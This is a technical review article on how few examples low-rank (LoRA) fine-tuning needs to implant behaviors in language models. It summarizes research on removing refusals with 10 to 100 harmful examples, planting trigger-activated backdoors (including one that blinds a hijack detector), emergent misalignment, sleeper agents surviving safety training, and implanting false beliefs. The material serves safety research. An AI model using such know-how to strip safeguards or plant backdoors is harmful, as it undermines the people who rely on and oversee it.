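# How few examples suffice to implant a persistent behavior through low-rank fine-tuning

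## What low-rank fine-tuning changes, and what counts as an implanted behavior

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, to bring those outputs closer to a set of examples. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, the adapter. Companies use it to give a model a house style or teach it a specialist task. The same procedure can remove a model's refusals, restore them, implant a response to a secret phrase, or change what the model asserts as fact.

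The reported number of examples needed to implant a behavior ranges from one to many thousands. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, restored refusals with a single example. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted a response to a secret phrase with 25. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, used 6,000 samples of insecure code, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training on 10,000 documents to instill one fact. These counts measure different things, and comparing them requires some knowledge of what training does with an example.

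### Training on example conversations

An example is usually a short conversation: a user's message, called the prompt, and the reply that the trainer wants. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, prints ten of them, each a question about the weather in an American city with the correct call to a weather-lookup function as the reply. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Training compares those probabilities with the reply the trainer supplied. For a prompt x and a reply made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

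L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this sum, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. A reply the model would have produced anyway therefore adds almost nothing, and most of the loss comes from the few tokens the model rated unlikely. The prompt provides context, but its tokens need not count toward the loss. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source training program, lists reply-only loss as the default for prompt-and-reply data.

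The program then computes the gradient, which gives how the loss would change with a slight change in each trainable number. In one gradient step, it moves every trainable number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. A step usually averages over several examples, called a batch. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* defines an epoch as one full cycle through the training data, which can more plainly be called a pass. The number of steps in a pass is the number of examples divided by the batch size.

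### The LoRA formula

Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices, that multiply the lists of numbers passing through the model. Full fine-tuning may change every entry. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to confine the change to a product of two thin matrices. In the now-standard notation, each chosen matrix W becomes

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is the original matrix, which has d_out rows and d_in columns and stays fixed. Training changes only A, which has r rows and d_in columns, and B, which has d_out rows and r columns, where r is the rank. The constant α, which the trainer picks in advance, scales the whole change. Lelle set both α and r to 16, which makes the scaling factor α/r equal to 1.

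An adapter of rank r = 1 can only add more or less of one fixed pattern to a matrix's output. Its B is a single column b and its A is a single row a, so for an input x it adds α·b·(a·x). The number a·x measures how far x points along a, and the adapter adds the pattern b in proportion to it. An adapter of rank 16 has sixteen such pairs of column and row at each matrix.

A low-rank adapter contains far fewer numbers than the matrix it modifies. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-1 adapter for it has 4,096 numbers in A and 4,096 in B, or one for every 2,048 entries in the original. At rank 16 the adapter has 131,072 numbers, still under 1% of the original. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* puts a rank-1 adapter for all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, at about 3 million numbers. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted only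 two kinds of matrix at rank 4, which cut the file needed for a customized version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the base model, the model before this round of fine-tuning. While B is tiny, changes to A barely affect the output, so learning starts slowly, which is a drawback in short runs. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and preliminary evidence suggested a ratio closer to fifteen for runs of under about 100 steps. Experiments with a handful of examples are often that short. If they use a learning rate chosen for full fine-tuning, LoRA could easily seem to need more examples than it does.

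### What a count of examples leaves out

The table sets out two published experiments, together with the sample settings in OpenAI's guide applied to the smallest file that OpenAI accepts.

| Run | Distinct examples | Passes | Gradient steps | Learning rate | Where the examples came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, restoring refusals | 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | an algorithm's pick from 256 candidates |
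| Lelle, planting a secret phrase | 25 altered, among 571 | about 5.6 | 200 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ at most | a random draw from the training set |
| OpenAI, minimum file | 10 | 10 | 100 | a multiplier of 1; base rate not given | the customer |

Lelle trained a rank-16 adapter on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model. Zhang and colleagues used several open models with seven or eight billion weights, as well as GPT-4.1, for which OpenAI's minimum required them to use ten examples instead of one. Their main text doesn't specify whether the repair used low-rank or full fine-tuning, and OpenAI's guide doesn't specify which method OpenAI uses.

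The number of times a model is trained on each example is the easiest quantity to overlook. Lelle's program ran for 200 steps of 16 examples each, or 3,200 presentations in total, so each of the 25 altered examples appeared five or six times. Under Adam, the usual optimizer, each step changes a trainable parameter by roughly the learning rate, so many passes over a small dataset at a high learning rate can change the weights more than one pass over a large dataset.

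The length of the examples also matters. In Lelle's data the desired reply is a single word, so the 25 altered examples contain 25 words of reply in total. The documents that researchers use to instill false facts are texts such as news articles and textbook passages, and every token in them is a training target. The gap between the two kinds of experiment is therefore much wider in tokens than in number of examples (25 against 10,000).

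Zhang and colleagues used a search algorithm to select their one example. The algorithm looked for the candidate that would bring the damaged model's responses to harmful prompts back toward the original model's without hurting its performance on an ordinary task. The search therefore used a collection of harmful prompts and task data, and only the final training used a single example. The choice of example mattered for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which answered 95.2% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmful examples. A general-purpose refusal reduced that rate to zero, while a refusal about malware reduced it to 16.4%. Even the worst choice produced most of the reduction, which suggests that selection accounts for only the remainder.

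With 22 altered examples, Lelle's success rate averaged 69% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. In each run, one random seed set the choice of examples, the starting values of A and the order of the data, so we can't tell which of these caused the spread.

### Kinds of behavior and how researchers measure them

An implanted behavior is one that appears on new inputs after fine-tuning, without any instruction in the prompt, and that did not reliably appear before fine-tuning. A low training loss does not show that a behavior has been implanted, or even that the model can repeat its training text. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained adapters on Qwen3-8B to memorize passages and found cases where the average loss was close to zero but almost none of the generated tokens were correct, because one early mistake caused errors in the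 tokens that followed. Researchers therefore have to run the model and check its output, including on inputs where the behavior should not appear.

Refusals are usually tested with a fixed list of harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the unwanted behavior appears, which here means the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Zhang and colleagues used 330 requests and had a separate classifier judge the replies. The final rate has to be compared with the rate before any tampering, when Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.5% of the requests and Mistral 7B answered 23.6%. A final rate of 16% would therefore be a full recovery for Mistral but a poor one for Llama. Tests of restored refusals also need to check that the model still answers harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues checked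 that the repaired models still performed ordinary tasks such as writing database queries. That would expose a model that had stopped answering, though perhaps not one that had begun to refuse innocent questions on sensitive-sounding subjects.

A backdoor is an implanted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger can be almost anything. Those in *LoRA-Patch* (2026) include a nonsense word ("BadMagic"), a topic, a phrase giving the current year, and a combination that requires all three. Lelle used a citation of a technical standard, placed before the prompt. The model labeled prompts as benign or as attempts to hijack another AI system, and the trigger was supposed to make it label hijacking attempts benign. Lelle reported the attack success rate with the trigger present, the share of hijacking attempts the model still detected without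 it, and overall accuracy on unaltered inputs. An adapter trained without altered examples had a success rate of 1.7%, or one of 60 test inputs.

Distinguishing a backdoor from general damage requires testing the model without the trigger as well as with it. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 100 question-and-answer pairs with a trigger and 100 without. Their main text doesn't give the number of passes or the method for this attack. With the trigger, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each answered 92.7% of harmful requests. Without it, Llama answered 12.4%, so it had acquired something close to a real backdoor. Qwen still answered 58.2%, which means it had largely lost its refusals.

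A persona is a stable manner, set of traits or identity that a model shows across unrelated questions. Researchers measure it by asking about subjects absent from the training data. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that follows training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, using a method that OpenAI does not disclose. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. They found no similar effect in control models trained on secure code, on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it (for teaching, say), or on examples of complying with harmful requests. The insecure-code models still refused most openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone would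 have missed the change.

Belief is the loosest of these terms. In practice, it means that the model asserts a claim and reasons from it. Researchers implant beliefs by synthetic-document fine-tuning, which trains the model on many generated texts that take the claim for granted. They then question the model directly and indirectly. The natural controls are questions about related facts that the documents don't address, and the base model's answers. The documents don't have to be convincing. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a Llama model rated documents on many subjects as obviously machine-made and still changed its answers after training on them.

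### Four senses of "persistent"

The weakest sense of persistence is that the behavior appears on new prompts, which is already part of the definition of an implanted behavior. OpenAI recommends holding back some of the data as a control group to test this. But held-back data resembles the training data, so the rate measured on it may overestimate the rate on less familiar prompts. Betley and colleagues, for example, got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in a code-like format, close to that of the training examples.

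A behavior may also have to withstand contrary prompts, such as a user arguing with the model over several turns or an instruction to act differently. This tests the behavior's strength within a conversation, without changing the model's weights.

Persistence through further ordinary training is different, because that training changes the weights, though without targeting the behavior. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that even harmless, commonly used datasets weaken refusals, though less than harmful data does. Zhang and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B to summarize chat conversations raised the success rate of attacks on it from 1.5% to 30.9%.

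In the most demanding sense, a persistent behavior survives deliberate repair, or realignment, which is further fine-tuning meant to restore the model's original behavior. The standard reference is the "sleeper agents" work of Hubinger and colleagues, which trained whole models rather than adapters. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training on inputs designed to provoke the bad behavior. In some cases, this last kind of training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. Yet the one-example repair of Zhang and colleagues took their backdoored Llama-3.1-8B from 92.7% to zero. The two results involve different backdoors and different training, and neither shows how durable backdoors are in general.

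All four senses assume that the adapter stays in place. Anyone who has it as a separate file can remove it and recover the base model exactly. Hu and colleagues point out that even after someone has added BA to the weights, subtracting it restores the base model. A user who receives only the merged weights cannot do this.

Examples placed in the prompt do not have this lasting effect. A model shown ten sample replies at the top of a conversation will often imitate them, but its weights stay the same, so the examples don't affect the next conversation unless someone supplies them again. The effect can also be weaker within the conversation. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a model trained to treat whatever facts appear in a marked block of the prompt as true. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the resulting beliefs gave way more readily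 under repeated push-back than beliefs trained into the weights with one pass over 10,000 documents. Some effects may not arise from prompting at all. According to a referee's summary in the *Peer Review File* for Betley and colleagues' article, the insecure code produced no emergent misalignment when it was given as examples in the prompt.

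## Theory: how much an adapter can store and how much a behavior needs

An adapter has far fewer parameters than the model it modifies, so it can hold only a limited amount of information. If a behavior needed more than that, a higher rank would help but more examples would not. Whether a small fine-tune ever reaches this limit depends on how much information its examples contain compared with the adapter's capacity, both measured in bits.

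A loss converts directly into bits. When a model gives a token probability p, a code based on the model's predictions takes −log₂ p bits to encode that token, so a token at probability 0.5 takes one bit. The sum over a whole reply is the length of the shortest message that would convey the reply to someone who already has the model.

### What the training data supplies

In supervised fine-tuning, every token of the reply is a target, so the amount of information grows with the number of tokens. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that each token usually provides about one bit. Reinforcement learning provides much less information. The model writes its own answer, called an episode, and receives a reward instead of a reply to copy. If the reward only indicates whether the answer is right or wrong, it provides at most one bit, even when the answer is thousands of tokens long.

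This can be made exact for policy-gradient methods, the common kind of reinforcement learning for language models. Each update multiplies the direction that would make the sampled answer more likely by the advantage, a single number for how far the reward exceeded the average. The direction depends only on the model and its answer, so all the update's information about what the trainer rewards comes from the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, each episode provides at most log₂ B bits of that information. A model that never earns a reward always has the same advantage and learns nothing.

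Thinking Machines Lab applied this to a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. In their experiments, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on such problems. *Learning to reason in 13 parameters* (Morris et al., 2026) used far fewer parameters.

The same reasoning predicts that in supervised training, low-rank adapters will fall behind once the dataset is large enough. Thinking Machines Lab tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512, making one pass over a large instruction-following dataset and one over part of a reasoning dataset. The lab tried a range of learning rates at every rank so that a poor choice would not distort the comparison. High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve, with the loss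 falling in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Low-rank adapters followed this curve at first, but then their loss began to fall more slowly, and this happened sooner at lower ranks.

For small fine-tunes, the beginning of these curves matters more than the end, and the rank made almost no difference there. The curves were so close together that the experimenters worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank. The factor α/r explains this. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each a column of B times a row of A, and the first training step changes every piece by the same amount on average. Dividing the sum by r turns it into an average, whose expected size does not depend on r.

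That result depends on α staying fixed while r varies, as in these runs (α = 32). In the backdoor experiment, Lelle set α equal to r. Using that convention at several ranks gives the higher ranks a larger first update, so a higher-rank adapter may seem to need fewer examples only because it takes bigger steps.

### How many bits an adapter holds

Comparing bits of data with a count of parameters requires knowing how many bits each parameter can store. Thinking Machines Lab used the estimate from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025), which found that language models store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. That estimate came from whole models storing triples such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). The figure for an adapter could well differ, because its parameters affect the output only through a frozen network.

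Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the capacity of adapters directly by training them to memorize random tokens. A model can lower its loss on ordinary text either by storing it or by getting better at the language, but random sequences have no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits in total. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 404. They raised the number of sequences until the total number of bits stored stopped growing, and took the largest total as the capacity. As a check, they scored sequences that had not been in the training data, and training shortened their encodings by less than a quarter of a bit each.

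| Base model | What training changed | Trainable numbers | Steps | Bits stored per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 2.2 million weights | every weight | 2.2 million | 256,000 | 3.95 |
| Same | rank 16, all layers | 197,000 | 256,000 | 3.40 |
| Same | rank 5, feed-forward layers only | 38,000 | 256,000 | 3.06 |
| Same | rank 8, attention layers only | 37,000 | 256,000 | 2.03 |
| Same | rank 1, all layers | 12,000 | 256,000 | 2.39 |
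| Qwen2.5-0.5B | rank 1, all layers | 550,000 | 64,000 | 2.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | rank 1, all layers | 1.15 million | 16,000 | 2.00 |

Adapters store somewhat less per parameter than a fully trained model, and rank-1 adapters store less per parameter than rank-16 ones. Between those two ranks, total storage grew slightly faster than the rank r, in proportion to r^1.13. Placement mattered about as much. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately. For the same number of parameters, an adapter on the feed-forward layers stored 50% more than one on the attention layers, and on Qwen2.5-0.5B it stored more than four times as much. Thinking Machines Lab likewise found that attention-only adapters learned more slowly, even on small datasets. Adapters of the same rank can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

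These figures are probably a little low, because the stored total was still rising slowly when training stopped. They also come from models of at most 1.5 billion weights, so applying them to an eight-billion-weight model is an extrapolation.

Tan and colleagues attached a rank-16 adapter to a copy of the small model with random weights. It stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, against 2.80 on the pretrained copy. Most of the gap arose because the random model's output scores were too small to make any token likely. With one extra trainable parameter to multiply the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one. Pretraining thus gives an adapter no additional room for arbitrary data, so if a pretrained model picks up a behavior from ten examples, the reason must be something other than storage space.

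### The parametric memory law

Xu and colleagues approached the relation between rank and memory from the side of the loss. They trained adapters on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce passages of 50 to 10,000 tokens, replacing anywhere from none to all of the tokens with random ones, and also to recall entries from a phone book. The drop in average loss fitted a formula they call the parametric memory law:

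ΔL = C·rᵃ·ℓ⁻ᵇ + c

Here r is the rank, ℓ is the number of tokens to memorize, and the other letters are constants fitted to each model and kind of text, with C, a and b positive. Doubling the rank multiplies the first term by the same factor whatever the starting rank. Longer text reduces the gain per token. The formula explained more than 98% of the variation in every setting.

Two features of the experiment limit its use for estimating how many examples a behavior needs. The adapters covered only one or two layers of the model, so at a given rank they had far fewer trainable parameters than adapters covering every layer. The fit also excluded all runs with a final loss of 0.69 or below. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a probability of one half per token, and any token above one half must be the model's top choice. The law therefore describes adapters that cannot easily fit their text, and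 it does not cover a fine-tune on ten short replies, which any adapter can fit easily.

### A worked example

Suppose someone trains a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on ten replies of 200 tokens each.

- Room in the adapter: 3 million numbers × 2 bits = 6 million bits.
- Information in the replies: 10 × 200 tokens × 1 to 2 bits = 2,000 to 4,000 bits.

The adapter has at least 1,500 times the capacity it needs. Unusual replies would take more bits per token, but even if every token were picked at random from a vocabulary of 128,000, which takes 17 bits per token, the ten replies would take 34,000 bits, still under 1% of capacity. Filling the adapter would take 15,000 to 30,000 such replies.

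Storage therefore does not limit small behavioral fine-tunes, even at rank 1. It could matter for implanting false beliefs. Ten thousand documents of 500 tokens each would contain about 5 million bits at one bit per token, close to the capacity of a rank-1 adapter. But as Thinking Machines Lab points out, this kind of count estimates the bits needed to memorize a text word for word, which is more than a model needs to generalize from it. Documents that all repeat one claim share most of the relevant content.

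An adapter with room for its training examples may still fail to store them if they are presented too few times. Tan and colleagues hid secret codes in the data used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, training a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters for three passes over the data. In one version, there were 36 secrets of eight random digits, each worth 26.4 bits. Together they came to less than 1,000 bits, a tiny fraction of the adapter's capacity. Yet the adapter stored only 4.5 bits of a secret that appeared once in the data, and so was presented three times during training. It stored 18.9 bits of a secret that appeared four times in the data and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times.

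Tan and colleagues repeated the same experiment with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards the better ones. The adapter stored nothing about any of the secrets. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the data, at most ten of the model's 1,536 sampled answers were correct. GRPO did store some details of its training data in a separate test on addition, where the model already gave the right answer most of the time and so received rewards for complete correct answers. Rewards can strengthen a reply that the model sometimes gives, but supervised examples are needed to teach a specific reply that it almost never gives.

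Storing the examples also doesn't guarantee the right behavior on new inputs. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 worked cases of the rule 3x + 5y + 7. With ordinary fine-tuning at rank 2, the model recalled every training case they tested but got only 38% of new cases right. Raising the rank to 16 left recall unchanged and increased accuracy on new cases only to 41%.

### Whether a low-rank change is flexible enough

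An adapter with plenty of room might still fail if the behavior required a kind of change that low-rank matrices can't make. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, proved a limit on the rank that fitting a dataset requires. They assumed that the weights move so little that the model's outputs change in direct proportion to the change in the weights, an approximation with experimental support for many language tasks, though not for all. For N examples and K output scores per example, they showed that some best solution has a rank r satisfying

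r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN

The proof counts dimensions, treating the weight change as one block of a larger symmetric matrix. If that matrix has rank r, it can vary in r(r + 1)/2 independent ways without its rank increasing, while the training data fix KN quantities. When r(r + 1)/2 is greater than KN, one can alter the matrix without changing any prediction on the training data until its rank drops by one. Repeating this until r(r + 1)/2 is no greater than KN gives the bound.

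For a yes-or-no task K is 1, so ten examples need a rank of at most 4 and 25 examples a rank of at most 6. Four times as many examples need only about twice the rank. Jang and colleagues also showed that above this bound, after a slight perturbation of the loss, every point where gradient descent could settle is a best solution. For Lelle's 571 examples, treated as yes-or-no labels, this guarantee would start at rank 34. Lelle's adapter learned the backdoor at rank 16, which is consistent with the theorem because the rank it gives is sufficient but not necessary.

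The bound is much less useful for replies of ordinary length. Ten replies of 200 tokens contain 2,000 predictions, each with a score for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, KN is 200 million and the bound on the rank is about 20,000, but a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can't have a rank above 4,096. So the evidence that low ranks suffice for conversational behaviors has to come from experiments.

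### Excess description length

The number of examples a behavior needs probably depends on how much of it the base model can already do, since neither storage capacity nor flexibility explains why some behaviors need ten examples and others ten thousand. Researchers distinguish elicitation, which brings out something a model can already do, from teaching, which gives it something it lacks. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell them apart by measuring how much useful information a model takes from its training data.

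They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice has training prompts and their replies, while Bob has only the prompts. Alice could give Bob her fine-tuned model by sending billions of weights, but it takes fewer bits to send the replies and let Bob do the training. She encodes the first reply using the model's predictions, and the length of the encoding equals the model's loss on that reply. Both then train on the reply in exactly the same way, so their copies stay identical and become slightly better at predicting the next one. Alice encodes the second reply with the improved model, and they repeat the process for each remaining reply. The total length of her message is the sum of the losses on each reply just before the model trained on it.

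Part of that cost would remain however well the model had learned, because there are usually many acceptable ways to word a reply. The final model's average loss on new examples measures this remainder. Excess description length, or EDL, is what is left after subtracting it:

EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it) − n × (final loss on new examples)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five replies take 40, 12, 6, 5 and 5 bits to send, and the final model needs 4 bits for a new one. Alice sends 68 bits, the remainder is 5 × 4 = 20 bits, and the EDL is 68 − 20 = 48 bits, an average of 9.6 per example. Had training stopped after the first reply, when the model needed 12 bits for a new one, the EDL would have been 40 − 12 = 28 bits from one example. Further passes over the same five replies add nothing to what Alice sends, because Bob already has them, but they can still raise the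 EDL by lowering the final loss.

EDL measures only the learned information that helps predict new examples. If the replies are random, fine-tuning doesn't make the model better at predicting new replies, so the expected EDL is zero even if the model has memorized all its training data.

For elicitation, Donoway and colleagues predict the pattern in the illustration: a small total, most of it from the first few examples, so that EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. For teaching they predict a large total and an EDL per example that rises before it falls. They derive the rise from a simple model in which a task has K separate parts, each example reveals one part at random, and knowing a part saves Δ bits whenever it comes up. With n examples,

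EDL/n = (KΔ/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

If K is 100, ten examples give about 0.05Δ each, because most new inputs involve parts that the model hasn't seen. The amount per example peaks at about 0.3Δ near 179 examples, then falls as more examples repeat what the model already knows. On this account, a handful of examples can't teach a behavior that needs many separate pieces of knowledge, whatever the adapter's rank.

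Donoway and colleagues also report that adapters start to fall behind full fine-tuning at around 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter for elicitation, and above 1 bit for teaching. They do not derive these thresholds from theory. The ten replies in the worked example supply at most 4,000 bits for 3 million parameters, or about 0.001 bits per parameter, below the lowest threshold.

Experiments so far agree with the broad distinction. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that when a model already has a capability, a few bits in a single example can unlock a large share of its best performance on the task. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Both papers study capabilities such as arithmetic. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language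 Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to behaviors and finds that models need fewer trainable parameters to learn a behavior they already have in hidden form.

Restoring refusals in a chat model looks like elicitation, since the model learned to refuse before anyone tampered with it. Implanting a made-up fact requires teaching. Implanting a backdoor combines elicitation and teaching, because the model can usually produce the unwanted reply already but has not learned to connect it with the trigger.

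### An illustration: nine examples

If a model can already show several behaviors, the examples only have to indicate which one the trainer wants. Donoway and colleagues describe an idealized learner that considers m possible rules, all equally likely, and sees an example that fits only one of them. With 1,024 rules, that example provides the ten bits needed to identify the right one, but only because it is surprising. If a single rule predicts the answer "yes", the learner gave "yes" a probability of 1 in 1,024, so its loss on that answer is ten bits. An answer that half the rules predict provides one bit.

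Most real examples give only partial evidence for a behavior, but that evidence accumulates. As a hypothetical illustration, suppose the odds that the trainer wants a certain behavior start at one in a million, and each reply in the training data is eight times as likely under that behavior as under the alternative. Each example then provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of evidence and, by Bayes' rule, multiplies the odds by eight.

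| Examples seen | Odds for the behavior | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 1 to 31 | 3% |
| 6 | 1 to 3.8 | 21% |
| 7 | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
| 8 | 17 to 1 | 94% |
| 9 | 134 to 1 | 99.3% |

Going from one in a million to 99% takes 26.6 bits, and nine examples at 3 bits each supply 27. The behavior would barely show during the first five examples, then appear over the next three or four. The strength of each example matters more than the starting odds. Starting from one in a trillion, the learner would need 16 examples at 3 bits each, whereas starting from one in a million with half a bit per example, it would need 54. The calculation assumes that the examples are independent, so ten refusals in nearly the same words would count for much less than ten different ones.

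Gradient descent need not follow this rule. Suppose, in the same illustration, that one trainable number z is the natural logarithm of the odds, and that the model predicts each reply with a weighted mixture of the two behaviors. The gradient's magnitude is then the difference between the behavior's probability before the example and its Bayesian probability after. At odds of one in a million, Bayes' rule raises the probability from 0.000001 to about 0.000008 after a 3-bit example, which increases z by 2.1. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 1 increases z by only 0.000007. The steps get larger as the probability rises, but so slowly at first that the behavior would take about 143,000 of them to emerge.

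Adam moves z by roughly the learning rate at each step, however small the gradient is. At Lelle's peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, a single number would still need about 92,000 steps. Real adapters need far fewer because they have millions of numbers that all move at once, and the effects on the output add up. How far the model moves per example therefore depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the adapter's layout as well as on the evidence in the example. Donoway and colleagues make the same point about EDL, which can change with the training procedure even when the model and data stay the same.

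An ideal Bayesian learner also gains nothing from seeing the same example twice, whereas gradient descent keeps raising the probability of the reply on every pass. Zhang and colleagues made ten passes over their single refusal, and the formula doesn't account for the last nine. Gradient descent can also do more than choose between two existing behaviors. It changes whatever weights lower the loss, which can alter behavior more broadly than the examples call for. The backdoored Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, largely lost its refusals even without the trigger.

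## Experiments on removing and restoring refusals

If fine-tuning on a few examples mainly selects between behaviors a model already has, refusals should be easy to remove and restore. Experiments since 2023 support both predictions, although many used full fine-tuning or did not report the fine-tuning method.

### Removing refusals with 10 to 100 examples

In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, making five passes over each set. They tested the models on 330 other requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

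| Model | Method | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | full fine-tuning | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. The model trained on 100 examples remained useful for other purposes, scoring 7.46 out of 10 on a general test of conversation, compared with 8.00 for the original.

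GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have been close to saturation at ten examples, and Llama at 50. But the Llama runs used batches of ten, so ten examples gave only five gradient steps, while 50 gave 25. The lower rate at ten examples may therefore reflect shorter training as much as a smaller dataset. Qi and colleagues also varied the number of passes while training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same ten examples, which gave it a new, obedient identity. The share of answers with the top harmfulness score was 7.3% after three passes, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten.

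In an appendix, Qi and colleagues repeated some of the Llama runs with LoRA. With the 100 harmful examples, LoRA reached 80.6% and full fine-tuning 80.0%. With the ten identity examples, the figures were 67.3% and 72.1%. LoRA therefore removed refusals about as thoroughly with the same examples. After searching for settings that worked well in each case, however, they trained the adapters with a learning rate 20 times higher and two to four times as many passes over the examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports attack success rates of 72% to 79% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data.

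Fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened refusals, but less. Qi and colleagues trained models for one pass over about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, after removing the safety-related examples. The share of answers given the top harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama with full fine-tuning. Dolly, a similar dataset of about 15,000 examples, raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%. The starting rates vary between experiments because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

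The Alpaca figure for Llama was higher with LoRA, at 25.2%, than with full fine-tuning, but the LoRA run used batches of 16 and the full run used batches of 128, so the adapter took eight times as many steps. When Qi and colleagues reduced the batch size for full fine-tuning to 16, the rate rose to 23.6%, close to the LoRA figure. Raising the learning rate as well increased it to 46.4%.

### Restoring refusals with one example

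Zhang and colleagues tested whether training on a single refusal could undo this kind of damage. They trained three open models on 100 harmful examples, then trained them on one refusal for ten passes. The table shows attack success rates on the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues assembled. A different classifier judged the answers, so the rates are not directly comparable with those above.

| Model | Before tampering | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
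|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three models finished slightly below their original rates. The amount of harmful data made little difference. After 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100, one refusal brought the rates down to 0.0%, 17.0% and 10.6%. Model size made no obvious difference either, as the repair converged within ten passes on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The models also kept what they had learned from harmless data in the same run. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on math word problems mixed with 100 harmful examples solved 84.7% of test problems both before and after the repair, while its attack success rate fell from 93.6% to zero.

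The repair does not seem to have depended on the search that picked the single example from 256 candidates. Zhang and colleagues compared 14 refusals on different subjects, which left Llama-2-7B-Chat answering an average of 5.9% of harmful requests. The ten training passes matter more than the search for interpreting the number of examples. The one-example result applies only to open models, because the repair of GPT-4.1 used ten examples to reduce the attack success rate from 96.4% to zero.

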